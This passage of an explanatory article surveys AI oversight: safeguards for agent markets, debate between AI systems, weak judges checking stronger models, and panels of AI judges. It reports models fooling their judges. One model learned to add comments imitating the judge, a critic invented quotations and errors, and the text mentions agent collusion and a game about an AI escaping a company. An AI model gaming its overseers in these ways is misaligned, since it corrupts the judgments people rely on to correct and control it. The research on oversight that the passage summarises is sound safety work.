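- Agents pay for harm they cause to others. One that fills a shared database with near-duplicates, for example, pays a higher fee for each entry.
- Automatic brakes slow or stop trading when activity rises suddenly or one group takes too many resources.
- Insurers charge riskier agents more, and can refuse to cover agents with poor controls.

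The identity and record requirements are the most immediately useful, since investigators need them whether or not general intelligence ever emerges from a network. Bonds are harder to use. If an agent's owner can gain $1,000 from misconduct and the overseer catches it 20% of the time, the bond must exceed $5,000 to make misconduct unprofitable. The overseer must also take the bond from the right agent, which is hard when automated methods often identify the wrong one. And while a bond deters an owner who wants to keep the money, it may not deter an agent that is pursuing something else.

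Markets are also vulnerable to collusion. Tomašev and colleagues expect it and suggest looking for suspicious patterns in transactions. But identical prices, like those in Anthropic's experiment, can also result from honest competition between sellers with the same costs. To tell the two apart, an overseer would need to know the sellers' costs.

Each layer is meant to catch what the others miss, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the layers fail for largely different reasons. If four layers each miss 10% of dangerous events, 0.01% get past all four when the misses are independent, and 10% do when every layer misses the same events. Several of the proposed layers rely on AI judges or monitors, and models from different developers often make the same errors, so the true figure could be much closer to 10% than one would expect from the design.

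The plan also faces practical obstacles. It would separate the market from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, and require human approval before agents affect the outside world. But agents are valuable largely because they can affect the outside world, and people could not approve actions as fast as agents would take them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which introduced the idea of a "sandbox economy", describes a default in which agents take part in the existing human economy. An insulated market would have to draw agents away from that default.

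Safety checks also take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents will be able to charge more. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) warns that verifying each agent doesn't assure the safety of the whole system, and it also calls for certification that doesn't penalise those who comply. Neither proposal includes evidence that buyers would pay more for certified agents. If they wouldn't, only a rule that applies to everyone could protect the careful agents, and it would need international agreement to stop careless ones from moving elsewhere.

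Somebody would have to enforce such a rule, and whoever controls the market's identities and brakes would have great power over it. That might be a company, a government or, in the worst case, the group of agents the system was meant to contain. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this danger and describe many of their measures as undeveloped, so their proposal is best treated as a research programme. Before any such market is built, developers can test the groups they already sell, and operators can keep joint records and accept liability for joint results.

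## Can a group of weaker AI overseers check a stronger system?

Weaker AI overseers can sometimes check a stronger system, but mainly when another strong system points out errors for them to verify. Adding more judges has helped much less. Panels of AI judges usually match or fall short of their best member, even when the judges come from different developers.

### Supervising a more able system

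*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three levels of difficulty in supervising an AI system. On the easiest tasks, a person can show the system what to do, such as how to label a picture. On harder tasks, the person can't do the task but can recognise success, such as when a simulated robot does a backflip. On the hardest tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice.

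The third level causes problems in training because developers improve models by rewarding answers that a judge approves. If the judge misses a kind of error, the model can learn to make it. Researchers call the search for a solution scalable oversight. The judge may be a language model, such as an older one that helps train its successor.

A vote among weak judges can correct mistakes that most of them don't share, but it doesn't help when none of them knows how to make the necessary check. Irving and colleagues proposed helping a weak judge by having two strong systems argue in front of it.

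### How judged debate works

1. Two debaters receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements that support their own answer or expose a flaw in the other's.
3. After a fixed number of statements, the judge picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards each debater for winning, so one's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose a judge must decide how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but one debater, Alice, claims 7. The judge can add and test a single number, but doesn't have time to test all 16. In a procedure that Irving and colleagues describe, Alice must also give the count for each half of the range, and the other debater, Bob, picks the half where her count is wrong.

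| Range | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but whenever a total is false, the count for at least one of its halves must be false too. The judge has checked four sums and one number. With a million numbers, the debate would take only about twenty rounds.

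Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume perfect debaters and a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With a debate, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with similarly limited memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could only check answers that come with a short proof.

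For questions in ordinary language, the method depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The reasoning is that a liar must defend every false statement, while the opponent needs to expose only one. Irving and colleagues treat whether the assumption is true as a question for experiments.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to a particular false digit in advance, so about half of the gain over random pixels came from that requirement.

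### Arguments too long to refute

Bob wins the game about primes because he can always tell which half is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where he can't. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the numbers that could be its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither can tell which, so Bob has to guess and usually loses.

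Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Barnes had already seen such arguments in debate experiments in 2020. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar that does exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a person could check, which gives up much of the benefit of a short debate.

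Prover-estimator debate keeps the debate short by giving the two sides different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one of them and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns a reward for correctly saying whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, in proportion to the size of the error. Bob can now defeat the argument about the huge number without finding a factor, by giving each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so will probably pick a true one and show only that Bob was off by 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, Bob's error shrinks to about 1 point.

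Low probabilities can also defeat an honest argument if it depends on every one of its parts. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument. In a stable argument, if each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance, where ρ is a modest number. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion needs all of 100 smaller claims to be true, ρ is 100.

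With d rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1). For three rounds, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/100,000,000 when ρ is 100, which would be hard to detect in noisy training. The procedure also rejects true claims that have no stable argument. This is safer than accepting false claims, but it could rule out many long chains of reasoning. The theorem answers the objection in principle, though trained models may not play as well as it assumes.

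### Does debate help weaker judges in practice?

Two studies from 2024 compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and got different results. Khan and colleagues asked questions about passages that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Kenton and colleagues extended the test to mathematics, code, logic and questions involving images. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and a judge with the same information as the debaters did not consistently do better with a debate than alone. Some of the earlier gain therefore probably came from debaters showing the judge evidence rather than from better checking.

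In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge could see everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debate version, the strong model also acted as a critic that agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score. This score averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts every solution does badly.

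| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

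The gap in problem-solving ability was about 9 points in each of the first two pairs, but only one of them gained, so the gap doesn't explain these results. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The three pairs that gained met both conditions, and the other two met neither. Five pairs are too few to establish the rule or to separate the effects of the two conditions, but a developer can test for both before relying on a debate.

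In the pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Adding rounds of rebuttal didn't help further, so one good criticism may be enough.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested both people and AI models as judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy left it at about 50%. This evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their rise may be due to an unluckily low starting score. With fewer than 100 people in each condition, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. Among AI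 judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

### Training against a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, and its benefits may appear only in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. Neither model was given the correct answers.

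Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by adding comments to its solutions that imitated the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained such comments. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also served as a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

| Reward during training | Highest accuracy on test problems |
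|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

At their peak, both models trained by the weaker judge were better at mathematics than the judge. The critic raised peak accuracy by only 2 points, but it also kept accuracy from falling afterward. The second effect matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

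The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but the limit also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Allowing the first debater to write a rebuttal helped in this case. In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy increased even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

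Kenton and colleagues also used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The critic learned slowly, even though it could learn to recognise the true verdict itself. This is evidence against the assumption that truth has a natural advantage with a weak judge. All these results come from mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Persuasion may matter more in fields without such clear answers.

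### How far behind can an overseer be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the gap in ability. They rated models with Elo scores, a system from chess. Each model had a general rating and two ratings for each oversight game, one as the overseer and one as the system trying to get past it. The overseer wins with probability

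1 / (1 + 10^((overseen − overseer) / 400))

where both ratings are for the game. Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating in a game rises in a straight line with its general rating, except at the extremes, where a model is too weak to play at all or already plays as well as possible.

They then estimated how well a trusted overseer could control a system 400 general points stronger. Oversight could proceed in stages, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step must succeed. If two steps each have an 80% chance of success, both succeed only 64% of the time. The table gives the estimates for the best number of steps.

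| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find and vote out a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping a company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, while guessing almost never works in the other games. The estimates fall further as the gap grows. They are extrapolated from fitted lines, since Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and the models were deceptive because they were told to be. The differences between games are more informative than the exact percentages. In debates, more able judges did better, but more able debaters did hardly any better. In the code game, the stronger attacker gained more from its ability than the overseer did.

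### Judges favour models like themselves

An overseer can also fail because it shares the mistakes of the system it checks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the similarity of two models as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option. Chance agreement is the probability that they would choose the same option if they erred independently and picked among the wrong options at random. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 65.3%, of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42. Like other measures based on random guessing among wrong options, this one can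 overstate how much two models have in common.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Part of the reason may be that a judge can't recognise a mistake it would make itself.

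Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, AI judges will become less useful just as errors become harder for people to find.

Differences between models also help when a weak model trains a stronger one. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, a large model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after it trained on labels from a small model that scored only 79.2%. The gains were larger when the two models were less alike. However, the small model had already trained on the task, so despite its size it was more accurate than the large model at first.

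### Do panels of AI judges beat their best judge?

Irving and colleagues suggested using a majority vote of several judges to counteract judges who believe what they want to hear. Kohli compared a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families with its best member on four tests. In the first three, the judge decides how sentences relate to each other, and the right answer is the one that most of 100 people chose. In the fourth, the judge picks the better of two responses.

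| Test | Panel's vote | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time. Giving more accurate judges more weight hardly helped. An earlier study by Verga and colleagues favoured panels, but Kohli attributes that result to the study comparing panels with the average judge. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI question, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems.

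Adding other developers' models did little to make the errors independent. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different model families, and keeping only the best judge from each family slightly reduced the effective group size. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixed juries did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no panel clearly beat its most accurate judge. All three large language models in that study judged 83 items that Jev, a specialised judging model, had confidently got wrong. Their panel made the same error on 82 of them.

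The case for mixing developers is stronger when the aim is to reduce favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four model families favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Changing the mix of judges from a balanced panel altered the outcome of 18.5% of contests between two models.

Mixing different models also seems to help when AI judges discuss a case. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges planted beliefs, about half of them false, and showed the judges debates. After discussion, the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The accuracy of seven judges drawn from five OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often (16.5%) than they corrected wrong ones (8.6%). In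 the mixed panels, they corrected wrong answers more often (27.8%) than they abandoned right ones (11.1%).

This is the most encouraging result for mixed panels, but their lead over the best member is small. GPT-4o alone scored 60.9% after a debate with similar planted beliefs. The mixed judges also had different personalities, and Carro and colleagues did not test a plain vote among them. The planted beliefs suppressed much of what the models knew, since Gemini 3 Flash alone was right 96.0% of the time when no beliefs were planted.

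Votes among people had better results, but voting itself added only 1 to 4 percentage points. Individual judges were right about 61% of the time, while 62.5% of groups were right after a debate and 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more.

### When more judges help

As with any vote, a panel should beat its best judge when the judges are about equally good and make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each assess 80% of proposed solutions correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority is right 89.6% of the time. Now suppose each judge is still right 80% of the time, but 15% of the solutions contain a flaw that none of the judges can see, and the judges' other errors are independent. The majority is then right only 84% of the time, and adding similar judges cannot raise that above 85%.

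Training a model on the panel's rewards can make the shared mistake worse, because the model can learn to produce more solutions with the flaw the judges miss, and the 15% can grow. Adding one critic that can detect the flaw and explain it in a way the judges can verify might slow this growth, while adding three more judges that miss the same flaw would not.

Developers can measure judges' blind spots on problems with known answers, then choose judges that catch one another's errors. This is harder for the work that most needs oversight, because nobody has an answer key for problems that are too hard for any available judge. A panel that performs well on easier problems could still share a blind spot on harder ones.
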